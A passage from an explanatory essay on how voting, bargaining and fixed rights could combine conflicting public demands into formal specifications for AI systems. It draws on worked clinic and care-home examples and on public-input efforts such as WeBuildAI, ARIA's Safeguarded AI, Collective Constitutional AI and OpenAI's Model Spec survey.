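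None of these methods finds cases that the developers failed to imagine. Researchers chose the scenarios in the driving and kidney studies, and participants could judge only those. The homeless man whom the clinic's software cannot register does not appear in any trace from its records, so people could approve every trace without discovering that he is missing.

The remedy is to let participants propose cases before they judge any, so that the organiser's examples don't narrow their thinking. A question such as "When has a waiting list treated you or someone you know badly?" needs no technical knowledge. Case Law for AI, a project on the behaviour of AI systems, makes cases central to the process. It is unclear how many new faults such proposals would find, and participants can share developers' blind spots if they come from similar backgrounds. People also tend to propose cases that trouble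 them, so the organiser should keep proposed cases out of the random sample used to measure the error rate. If a proposed case involves something the specification has no terms for, the drafters must add them before they can test the case.

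## Combining the demands of stakeholders who disagree

When five members of a panel reject outcomes that the other ninety-five accept, the program must still either allow those outcomes or prevent them. The same judgements can lead to different results depending on the rule used to combine them.

### Requiring everyone's demands at once

An organiser can try to avoid the problem by allowing only the traces that every group accepts, but there may be none. Suppose the clinic's patients demand an appointment within 30 days, its clinicians demand at least 20 minutes per appointment, and its manager forbids overtime. At 20 minutes each, the clinic's 60 daily referrals need 20 hours of clinicians' time, but their contracts provide only 16. The clinicians can see 48 patients a day, so the queue grows by 12 a day until somebody waits longer than 30 days. Any two of the demands are compatible, but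 no program can meet all three. A solver can prove this, but the proof doesn't show which demand to drop.

Requiring unanimity also gives every group a veto. A manager who would accept a little overtime therefore has a reason to claim that he would accept none. If the groups can't agree, the clinic keeps its paper list, which he may find acceptable.

Stakeholders may all accept a random choice between two AI systems even when neither system alone would be accepted by all of them. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) considers stakeholders who must agree on which AI system to release. Each scores the candidates on a personal scale and rejects anything below a personal minimum. The task is to find a choice that everyone accepts, or to prove that none exists, by asking stakeholders only whether they accept or reject each proposal.

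Dividing requests between two programs can satisfy stakeholders who disagree if their demands concern averages. Suppose one booking assistant answers 95 per cent of requests and makes 4 serious errors in 10,000, while a simpler one answers 60 per cent and makes none. The manager requires 85 per cent, and the patients tolerate 3 errors in 10,000. Sending between 72 and 75 per cent of requests to the more capable assistant and the rest to the simpler one satisfies both. But if a patient insists that the program must never delete a record, sending even 1 per cent of requests to a program that might do so breaks her rule.

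### Voting on one clause at a time

When groups can't all have what they want, voting on each clause separately can produce a contradictory specification, even if every group's own view is consistent. Suppose three groups in a care home are deciding what a robot like ALMI should do after a resident falls.

| Group | A fall is an emergency (p) | If it is an emergency, call without consent (if p then q) | Call without consent (q) |
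|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurses | Yes | No | No |
| Residents | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The nurses think the robot needs consent even in an emergency. The residents would let it override them in an emergency but don't think a fall is one. Both positions are consistent, but the majority's specification contradicts itself, because its first two clauses together require a call without consent and its third forbids one.

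Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in "Aggregating Sets of Judgments" (2002) that replacing majority voting with some other rule does not remove the difficulty. They asked for a rule with these properties:

- *Universal domain.* The rule works for every combination of views, provided that each person's own view is complete and consistent.
- *Anonymity.* Exchanging two people's answers makes no difference to the result.
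- *Systematicity.* The result for each statement depends only on people's judgements of that statement, and in the same way for every statement.
- *Rational results.* The collective view is complete and consistent, and includes whatever follows from it.

No rule has all four properties if people vote on two independent statements p and q, a compound such as "if p then q", and their negations.

The care home's example is enough to prove this for three groups. Anonymity and systematicity mean that the result for a statement depends only on how many groups accept it. Exactly one of a statement and its negation must pass, so in a 2–1 split either the majority always prevails or the minority always does. If the majority prevails, the result is the contradiction in the table. If the minority prevails, the result rejects both p and "if p then q" but accepts q. That is also a contradiction, because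 in standard logic "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false.

Any solution must give up one of the properties. The groups could vote only on the premises, p and "if p then q", and deduce the conclusion from the results. This gives up systematicity, since votes on q no longer count. The care home gets a reason it can apply to other emergencies, but its robot calls without consent even though two of the three groups object.

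Ranking the rules also gives up systematicity. The groups vote on the statements in order of importance and skip any statement that their earlier decisions already settle. Here the order determines the whole outcome:

| Order of voting | Resulting specification | Whose view it matches |
|---|---|---|
| p, then "if p then q" | A fall is an emergency, and the robot calls | Relatives |
| q, then p | A fall is an emergency, but the robot needs consent | Nurses |
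| q, then "if p then q" | A fall is not an emergency, and the robot needs consent | Residents |

A chair who knew in advance how people would vote could get any group's specification adopted. If an organiser wants to rank rules, as the rulebooks for self-driving cars do, agreeing on the ranking before anyone knows whom it favours is safer.

### Voting on whole specifications

The groups could instead vote on complete specifications, each of which is consistent, so the winner cannot contradict itself. In the care home, however, each group votes for its own specification, and the result is a three-way tie. Counting shared statements does not break the tie, because every pair of groups disagrees on exactly two statements. The groups need to give more information, perhaps by ranking the specifications.

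*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the outcome depends on how votes are counted. Its example has 23 voters and three options, which could be three versions of the clinic's rule on missed appointments.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
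| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three voting methods produce three different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. An instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The ranked-pairs method compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which forms a cycle, so the method drops the narrowest victory, A's over B, and B wins.

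Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets four requirements for combining people's rankings. The method must accept any set of rankings, produce a complete and consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and order any two options A and B using only people's preferences between them. Conitzer and colleagues report that the usual lesson is to relax the last requirement and let people's views of other options affect the order of A and B.

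Whoever draws up the list of options has power over the result, since adding option C can change whether A ranks above B. That power is hard to avoid when people vote on whole specifications. Twenty yes-or-no clauses allow up to 2²⁰ specifications, more than a million, so someone has to choose a shortlist for voters.

### Mean and median thresholds

Votes on a single number cannot contradict one another in this way. Suppose five people would tolerate at most 1, 2, 2, 5 and 50 failed emergency calls per 10,000 falls. The mean is 12 and the median, the middle answer, is 2. The one vote for 50 raises the mean above what the other four people would accept.

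The mean has a good reputation partly because it can work well for guesses about facts. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) describes a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the mean came very close. The failure rate a person will tolerate is not an estimate of a true number, as those guesses were. The care home might reasonably average experts' estimates of how often the robot fails, but it needs a different justification for averaging the failure rates people will tolerate.

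The mean also rewards exaggeration. The person who wants 50 can get exactly 50 by answering 240:

(1 + 2 + 2 + 5 + 240) ÷ 5 = 50

She gains nothing if the median is used, because it stays at 2 whatever she answers. In general, someone whose ideal is above the median can move it only by answering below it, which moves the result further from what they want. The reverse is true for people whose ideal is below the median.

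This protection against misreporting requires that people vote on one number and that each person likes a result less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. A nurse's preferences might have two peaks. She might accept a robot that fails once in 10,000 falls, because nobody needs to watch it, or one that fails 50 times, because staff will keep checking on residents themselves. She fears a rate of 10 in 10,000, at which staff stop checking but calls still fail. She may then have a reason to misreport her ideal.

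More seriously, the median does not account for who bears the risk. If the person who answered 1 is the resident who might lie on the floor, the median of 2 is twice the number of failures she would tolerate, and it would still be 2 if she had answered 0. If two residents would each tolerate 1 failure and three managers would each tolerate 50, the median is 50, while the mean is 30.4, which is closer to what the residents would tolerate. An organiser can give extra votes to the people who bear the risk, but must then decide whose risk counts and for how much.

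### A vote among models at a food charity

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food with organisations that can use it and finds volunteers to deliver it. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending more food to needier places could mean longer drives. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors to design a program that balanced recipients' need against driving distance.

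Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients, which differed in factors such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. The researchers used these choices to fit a model that scores any recipient roughly as that participant would. Participants could also write scoring rules themselves. Of the 15 who completed every stage, ten chose the fitted model to represent them and five chose their own rules. The method affected the values people expressed. One staff member favoured poorer areas when she wrote rules but travel time when she compared pairs, and she kept the fitted model because it seemed more practical.

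For each donation, 23 models rank the eligible organisations and a Borda count combines the rankings. A dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice. The models' votes are weighted by role. All but one participant thought that influence should depend on a person's role, and on average they gave staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. With three models from staff and eight from recipient organisations, each staff model counts about five times as much as each recipient model.

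The researchers then ran the program on 1,760 past donations.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The stakeholders' votes may not explain all of these good results. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so a program can spread donations evenly without consulting anyone. The poverty rates and distances are better evidence that the models contributed something. A comparison with a program that the staff had designed alone would show how much, but *WeBuildAI* does not include one. The program was also not yet in daily use.

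Some benefits came before any vote. When the staff saw one another's models, they discovered that they disagreed about whether larger or mid-sized organisations should have priority. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some did not. Participants generally trusted the charity more afterwards, though one volunteer trusted it less because the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

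The people who eat the food had no vote. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought these people knew too little about the delivery process to weigh its effects on others, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, which examines programs that assign students to schools, raises the wider objection that methods based on individual preferences may hinder distributive justice. Parents' rankings, for example, do not increase the number of good schools.

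A Borda count is also awkward to specify formally. Suppose one model ranks three organisations a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Then b has three points, a has two and c has one. If c closes for the day, a and b tie with one point each. Whether the program ranks b above a therefore depends on whether c is open, so a short rule that mentions only a and b cannot specify their order. An engineer could still prove some general properties, such as that the program ranks one organisation above another whenever every model does.

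### How averaging overrides a minority

Lee and colleagues consider strategic voting unlikely in their system, because each model is used in many unpredictable decisions. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Feffer, Heidari and Lipton are more pessimistic about a related method that averages people's models instead of combining the models' votes. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) had applied this averaging method to the Moral Machine, a website on which 1.3 million people judged 18 million pairs of accidents involving self-driving cars.

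The method describes each outcome by a list of numbers x, which might include how many passengers and pedestrians die. Each person has a list of weights θ and prefers the outcome with the higher total θ·x. The car follows the average of everyone's weights. To see whom this favours, Feffer and colleagues imagine a majority A and a minority D, where D makes up a share α of the population and everyone within a group has the same weights. The average points in the direction of

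θ_C = αθ_D + (1 − α)θ_A

Let φ be the angle between the two groups' weights. The groups disagree about a share φ/180° of randomly chosen pairs. If ψ is the angle between θ_C and θ_A, the minority gets its way in a share ψ/φ of those disputes. For a minority of 30 per cent, the formulas give these results:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes that the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
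| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 4.3% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and it wins least when the groups disagree most. If the groups are exact opposites, the majority's weights cancel the minority's and the remaining weight favours the majority, so even a minority of 49 per cent would lose every dispute.

People can do still worse if they misreport their weights. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its own true weights. Feffer and colleagues looked for equilibria, meaning pairs of reports that neither group could improve on by changing its own. One exists only if

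φ < 180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α))

which is about 155° for a minority of 30 per cent. At any such equilibrium the majority wins every dispute. At wider angles there is no stable pair of reports, because one group can always gain by changing its answer.

Few participants know enough about everyone else's answers to work out which false answers would benefit them most, so the results for truthful voters are probably more relevant to an organiser, although they still assume two uniform groups. It is also debatable whether a minority should win disputes in proportion to its size. If the disputes concern whether wheelchair users can get into the clinic, winning 30 per cent of the disputes may still leave those users unable to get in.

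Feffer and colleagues also consider taking the median of each weight separately, or adopting the weights of one person chosen at random. Both methods remove an individual's reason to lie. With the median, however, the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is truthful. Random choice gives each group a chance of prevailing in proportion to its size, but few people would want a lottery to set the rule for a self-driving car. The researchers conclude that better voting rules are not enough and that people also need a way to debate conflicting values.

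### Social choice in AI development

Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should use social choice theory, the theory behind these methods, because they are already combining people's preferences without saying how. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the preferred kind. The usual training method assumes that all the comparisons reflect one underlying scale of quality, apart from noise, so it treats a lasting disagreement between two groups of raters as noise. Developers can instead train a model on a written list of principles, but they must still decide who writes the list and what to do when the writers disagree.

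The paper gives fairer systems, better answers to factual questions and wider acceptance as expected benefits of explicit methods and reasons for research, but does not test them. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* objects that society has no single ethical view for such a method to find. Designers must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and some of the options could have catastrophic results. This is a good reason not to treat the result of a vote as what society wants, but a weaker reason to leave the choice to developers, because other approaches to machine ethics face similar problems, as the same paper acknowledges.

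*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending collective decisions to every stage of an AI system's development. Stakeholders would first decide whether the system should be built at all. They could then influence the training data and how it is labelled, the type of model, the training objective, and the system's behaviour in use. The researchers also treat the finished system as a voting rule that turns preferences into decisions. One could then analyse it like any other voting rule, for example by checking whether extra support for an option can ever make the system less likely to choose it.

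Bachmann and colleagues do not recommend a particular procedure or present empirical results. They recognise that somebody must decide how much weight each group gets at each stage, and suggest that a democratic body, such as a council with expert advisers, could decide this. Someone would also have to choose the council's members, so at some point an organiser has to start with a body that nobody has voted for.

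### Deciding which options to permit

Most voting rules choose a winner, but a specification usually permits many behaviours and forbids others. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how to decide by vote which options to permit. Each voter scores the options and says which ones are acceptable. The output is a set of permitted options, which may contain all of them or none. The paper comes from Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems, a project with funding from ARIA.

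The researchers give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it harms a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists. A simple approval threshold deals only with the first. To protect minorities, they adapt a rule by the economist Hervé Moulin. In a group of n voters, any s of them can block an option if none of them accepts it and each prefers more than a fraction 1 − s/n of the options to it. A quarter of the voters can therefore block roughly the quarter of the options that they like least, if they agree on which those are.

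By itself, this rule can permit options that hardly anyone accepts, as long as their opponents disagree about what is worse. Dong and colleagues therefore propose a version that compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who accept the option. It excludes any option that more than half of the voters reject, and it gives small groups only slightly more power than Moulin's rule does. The table shows how many of ten options a united minority of 100 voters could block if everyone else accepted all ten.

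| Size of the minority | Proportional rule | Approval-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 3 |
| 40 | 3 | 6 |

The researchers compared the rules on five datasets. One contains 319 sets of four AI-written answers to ethical questions, which people had ranked and could mark as unacceptable. In 50 sets, the rule requiring approval from half of the voters allowed an answer that a minority could have blocked under the proportional rule. In 52 sets, the proportional rule allowed an answer that fewer than half of the voters accepted. The approval-weighted rule provably does neither, so the experiment mainly shows how often the simpler rules go wrong in practice.

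Dong and colleagues assume that voters are truthful and leave strategic voting to later work. Someone could also manipulate the list of options. Because a minority can block only a limited share of the list, someone could protect the ten original options by adding ten that the minority hates even more. A group of 25 could then block only four of the new options, and the two that it could have blocked before would survive. The approval-weighted rule may also permit no options at all. Moulin showed that any rule giving a minority more than proportional power carries this risk.

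### Bargaining and rights

A vote records which option each person prefers, but often little about how strongly. In bargaining, people can give way on what matters less to them in exchange for what matters more. Residents who care most about their right to refuse help might accept an exception for fires if the nurses agree to respect every other refusal. Separate votes on the two clauses could not make agreement to one depend on agreement to the other.

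John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution is an exact version of this. Each party scores the possible agreements and its fallback, which is what it gets without an agreement. The solution is the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. Suppose the clinic's manager and its patients both score their fallback at zero and score three packages as follows.

| Package | Manager's score | Patients' score | Product | Product if the manager's fallback is worth 3 |
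|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 8 | None, because the manager would refuse |

Package B wins at first, but if the manager is content to keep using the paper list, so that his fallback is worth 3, package A wins instead. The manager gets more because he needs an agreement less, even though nobody's opinion of the packages has changed. This is the main objection to bargaining over the rules of a public service, since a patient in a town with one clinic can hardly threaten to leave. Bargaining also leaves out anyone without a representative in the negotiation.

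Fixed rights protect people who would lose both the vote and the negotiation. The organiser sets certain rules that no vote or negotiation can change, for example that the program never removes a patient without notice, and people then choose among the specifications that obey them. If R is the set of traces in which the program respects these rights, the chosen specification S must satisfy S ⊆ R, and engineers can prove that it does.

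Rights can also conflict with one another or with what the clinic can afford, and R may then be empty. Someone has to write the rights, and they protect people only from harms that somebody thought to list. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting participation by "public reason", meaning principles that everyone could accept, to keep out socially unacceptable views. They admit that nobody has settled how to draw that boundary ethically. A rule that protects a minority from the majority in one project might exclude the minority's own opinions in another.

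*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what a safety limit forbids, who set it, and whether it suppresses some groups more than others. The clinic could do this for its fixed rules and publish how the panel would have voted on each one. If most patients oppose a rule, they could then see whom it protects and ask the clinic to defend it.

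## Running a public process for an AI system's specification

The clinic has a list of most of its patients and can invite them. The developer of a language model with millions of users has no such list, and the model also affects people who have never heard of the company. Since 2023, several organisations have tried to give the wider public some influence over how AI systems behave. Most of these processes produced advice or rules in ordinary language, but one British programme has funded research on how the public could help write formal specifications.

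### ARIA's call for proposals

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme needs safety specifications for its proofs. ARIA's October 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, invited proposals on how a society should decide what these specifications contain. It offered £3.4 million to fund two to six teams from economics, law, and the social and political sciences for a first phase of up to 18 months.

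ARIA wanted processes in which representative groups could deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk thresholds. It expected some differences to remain after any discussion, so it also asked for voting rules or bargaining solutions for these. In the call, ARIA listed unstable moral judgements and averages that override minorities as limitations to overcome, citing research on both. It also asked about power, including how to make AI developers take account of the harm they could do to outsiders.

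Applicants could offer a mathematical theory, an algorithm, a philosophical insight or a decision procedure that an organisation could write into its bylaws. ARIA said it would judge projects by how far they shaped the design and use of AI systems, even after the programme ended, so a well-run discussion would fail by this standard if no engineers used its results.

### Risk curves

The call also asked for ways to elicit "societal risk curves", which the nuclear and aviation industries use to judge acceptable risk. A risk curve, also called an F-N curve, shows, for each number of deaths N, the expected number of accidents a year, F(N), that kill N or more people.

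A society can set a limit on the same chart, for example

F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ

where C is the permitted frequency of all fatal accidents and *a* determines how much rarer the larger ones must be. Suppose engineers have two designs for an AI system that controls a power grid, with these invented figures:

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | One every 10 years | One every 1,000 years |
| Deaths in each accident | 1 | 100 |
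| Expected deaths a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| F(1) | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| F(100) | 0 | 0.001 |

If C is 0.1 and *a* is 1, accidents that kill 100 or more people are allowed up to 0.001 times a year, and both designs pass. If *a* is 2, the limit falls to 0.00001, and design B's accidents are 100 times too frequent. The choice of *a* depends on whether 100 deaths at once are worse than 100 deaths in separate accidents, which engineering cannot settle. Panel members who don't understand exponents can still discuss which of the two designs they would prefer.

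The panel's answer could enter a formal specification almost directly, because a verifier can check a bound on F(N) for every N, relative to a world model. But the curve covers only deaths, and it doesn't show whether they all occur in one town. A new AI system also has no accident record, so its curve has to come from the world model. The panel must also choose a baseline. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. If the existing grid kills people, the panel has to decide whether lives the new system saves can offset deaths it causes.

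AI developers already set thresholds for unacceptable risk, but they do not necessarily ask the public about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 10 per cent for consulting the public or regulators about its risk tolerance, and found no evidence that the developer had asked the public what level of risk was acceptable.

### The six teams and a change of direction

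ARIA funded six teams:

| Project | Lead organisation |
|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Institute for Law & AI |
| Field Building for Better Formal Models of Society | Meaning Alignment Institute |
| AI-enabled Governance Models for Advanced AI R&D Organisations | Centre for Future Generations |
| Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification | University of Birmingham, with CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security |
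| Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems | University of Warwick |
| Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure | AI & Democracy Foundation |

In the Warwick project led by Markus Brill, Dong and colleagues developed mathematical rules for voting on which options to permit. These rules could become part of a public process but are not a public process on their own.

Aviv Ovadya leads the project most directly concerned with public specifications. Its aim, according to the AI & Democracy Foundation's web page *Adoption*, is to design deliberative processes for "defining formal safety specifications for advanced AI systems" and coordinate their implementation. Web searches turned up no specification, method or trial report from the project, but the team may not have published yet. ARIA (2024) planned for the work to begin in March 2025, so on that timetable an 18-month project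 would have ended only in September 2026.

ARIA has dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for the programme because general AI models were improving faster than expected, as David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). According to Ammann, the current director, £18 million moved to tools for modelling and verification, and the first applications will be in cybersecurity. She also considers early international agreement on the original approach less likely than before.

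The revised thesis still includes public deliberation and bargaining. Ammann wants specifications to reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". But the programme is due to end in late 2027, and all its funding for tools, which also covers this work, has already been allocated. In the 2024 call, ARIA promised another £1 million to study effects on society, with applications expected to open around late 2026. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists only a cybersecurity call as open.

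Cybersecurity is a sensible place to prove that the tools work, but it is a poor test of public deliberation because nearly everyone wants a firewall that attackers cannot get through. A program that ranks people on a waiting list would be a better test, since those people want different things from it.

### Rules for a chatbot from a thousand Americans

The best-known completed trial produced rules in ordinary language. In 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which organises public input on AI, invited about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for an AI chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the sample as roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an online platform where they could vote on existing rules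 or propose their own.

The organisers needed a list of principles suitable for training a model. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model assesses answers against a written list of principles, called a "constitution", and learns from those assessments. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers who rate answers.

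*C3AI* (2025) reports that the organisers selected rules according to the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and then trained and evaluated a model. The four people who turned the public's input into principles were all researchers on the project, according to the list of contributions in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024).

Even careful rewriting can change the meaning of the statements people voted for. Suppose 90 per cent of voters support "The AI should not give medical advice" and 80 per cent support "The AI should help people understand their symptoms". An editor might merge these into "The AI should explain symptoms but leave treatment to doctors". This is a sensible compromise, but nobody has voted on it. The summary in *C3AI* does not mention a second vote on the rewritten list.

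A large number of participants is also weak evidence of support for any one rule, since only some of them may have seen it. If 40 people see a late proposal and 60 per cent of them accept it, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so most of the public might reject it. A well-supported rule can still be unfair to the outvoted minority. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises this objection to the whole process, which it calls a kind of majority rule.

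According to the same paper, the model trained on the public's constitution performed at least as well as the one trained on Anthropic's own, so public input need not make a model worse. This does not show that the model obeys the public's rules, and *C3AI* noted in 2025 that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. A constitution influences training but does not define a set of permitted traces, so nobody can prove that the model keeps to it.

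Anthropic kept the final say. It used the public's full constitution to train only a research model, though it later used one of the clauses to train a released model. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists other advisory trials from 2023, including one with OpenAI in which the American public helped rank the risks of language models. The organisation's *Democracy and AI* reports that it ran a deliberation in 2025 on what would make an AI politically unbiased.

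### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes in ordinary language how the company's models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge possible answers to requests on sensitive subjects, but did not ask them to read the Model Spec. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 requests, ranked four answers to each and explained the ranking.

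A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

It is hard to tell whether 80 per cent is a good score. The shortfall may arise because the Model Spec conflicts with what people want, because participants disagree with one another, or because GPT-5 Thinking misread the document. OpenAI acknowledges that the result depends on which model reads it. With a formal specification, a solver could work out which answers the rules allow, which would rule out misreading as an explanation.

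OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and kept the suggestions that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model judged whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. But a researcher could not read every response from a much larger group.

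OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected some on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content but set aside proposals on tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI was less willing to change rules higher in the Model Spec's order of authority, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

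The company acknowledged that it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched their views, and that participants judged each answer without weighing one principle against another. For example, someone might want a model to write persuasive political messages for anyone who asks, without considering what happens when a campaign orders a million of them.

The arrangement has changed little since. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes collective alignment as one of several sources of public feedback, and staff from across the company must still approve final changes. In March 2026 OpenAI also released test scenarios that check how well its models follow the Model Spec. The tests address the gap that *C3AI* identified for constitutions, but they only sample the model's behaviour and don't cover every trace as a proof would.

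An academic trial went further than either company by ending with a vote on the finished text. Konya, Schirch, Irwin and Ovadya ran it three times with the American public. According to their abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, participants developed guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. GPT-4 turned points of consensus into clauses, which experts and the public revised before the vote. The output was again a set of rules in ordinary language.

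### Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale, the Democracy Levels, for how much power an organisation gives to a public process. Arnstein's ladder is a similar scale for citizen participation in general, but the Democracy Levels separate commitments that an AI developer can make one at a time. The table applies them to a health ministry that wants rules for removing patients from waiting lists.

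| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The ministry writes the rule alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | A panel makes recommendations, and the ministry uses them as it likes |
| L2 | Writes a decision ready for use | The ministry adopts the panel's rule unless it amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The ministry must adopt the rule if it is lawful and feasible |
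| L4 | Begins automatically | A binding panel meets whenever removals rise by a tenth |
| L5 | Governs the process itself | Public bodies decide when and how panels meet, and check one another |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at the step from L0 to L1, because it informed Anthropic's work without limiting the company's choices. The same process could have reached L2 if Anthropic had stated in advance how it would merge, reword and accept rules. It would have reached L3 if Anthropic had committed to adopting the result. By the same criteria, OpenAI's survey belongs at L1.

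A high level does not guarantee a good process. Meta's Oversight Board is at L4 for individual posts because its decisions about them are binding, but Meta did not design it to be representative. Meta's Community Forums on AI aim to be representative but only inform the company. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess separately whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the organisation can bind itself, and whether the public trusts the process. They warn that moving up the levels with a poor process can commit an organisation to a bad decision.

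Formal specifications make L2 harder to reach, because L2 requires a panel's decision to be ready for use. If the panel writes in English, someone has to translate its decision into formal language, and the translator has some of the discretion that L2 is supposed to remove. To reach L2, the panel would also have to check the formal version.

But a formal specification can make the grounds for a veto more precise. The ministry could promise to reject the panel's rules only if a solver proves that no program can satisfy them, and outsiders could repeat the check. The panel would need to examine the ministry's domain assumptions first, since almost any limit on waiting times is impossible to meet if the ministry assumes that clinics have very few clinicians.

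### Recording decided cases

A public process can also record decisions about individual cases and leave general rules until later. The AI & Democracy Foundation's Case Law for AI project explores this approach, borrowing from courts, where earlier decisions guide later ones. The foundation suggests that this may give participants a better experience and represent what they know more effectively. OpenAI makes a similar comparison, arguing that a written constitution cannot anticipate every case and that governance also needs rulings on difficult ones.

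The results of a case-based process might at first be advisory, but software can treat some of them as constraints. Suppose a panel considers patients who differ only in how many appointments they missed (m) and how many warnings they received (w). It permits the removal of a patient who missed two appointments after two warnings. If more missed appointments and more warnings can only strengthen the case for removal, then the decision covers every patient with

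m ≥ 2 and w ≥ 2

The panel then forbids removing someone who missed three appointments and received no warning. By the same reasoning, the program may not remove anyone who missed three or fewer appointments and received no warning. A patient who missed four appointments after one warning falls under neither decision, so the program must refer her case to the panel.

The software can also detect inconsistent decisions. If the panel later protects a man who missed three appointments after two warnings, it contradicts its first decision. The panel may have made a mistake, or the man may have been in hospital and the record had no place for that. If he was in hospital, the drafters should add hospital stays to the record and ask the panel to look at both cases again.

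This method suits lay participants, who seem to do better with single cases than with formulas. It still relies on some general rules, because someone had to decide that more warnings strengthen the case for removal. The number of possible cases also grows quickly with the number of facts. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 combinations, and a panel can discuss only a small share of them. Whoever chooses those cases therefore influences which questions have clear answers.

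### From a representative public to a formal specification

Web searches found no completed case in which a group representative of the public produced a machine-checkable specification. The program for the food charity in Pittsburgh came close in one respect by turning participants' preferences into code. But its researchers recruited people involved with the charity, and the program ranks recipients and does not specify what other code must do.

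Still, enough parts of a public process exist to describe how the whole might work. Suppose a health ministry plans to use one AI agent to manage appointments at every clinic in the country.

1. Mandate: the ministry lists the lines that a panel may change, the laws it may not change, and the grounds on which the ministry may reject its rules.
2. Selection: the ministry chooses a panel by lot and reserves seats for people whom a lottery would probably miss, such as patients without an address.
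3. Learning: panel members hear from clinicians, engineers and people who have lost appointments. They also learn what the agent can detect. If it can't distinguish illness from forgetfulness, a rule about good excuses will need a human to apply it.
4. Discussion of cases: members propose cases from their own experience before they see the organisers' examples. They then discuss and judge both, while the organisers keep some cases hidden for a later test.
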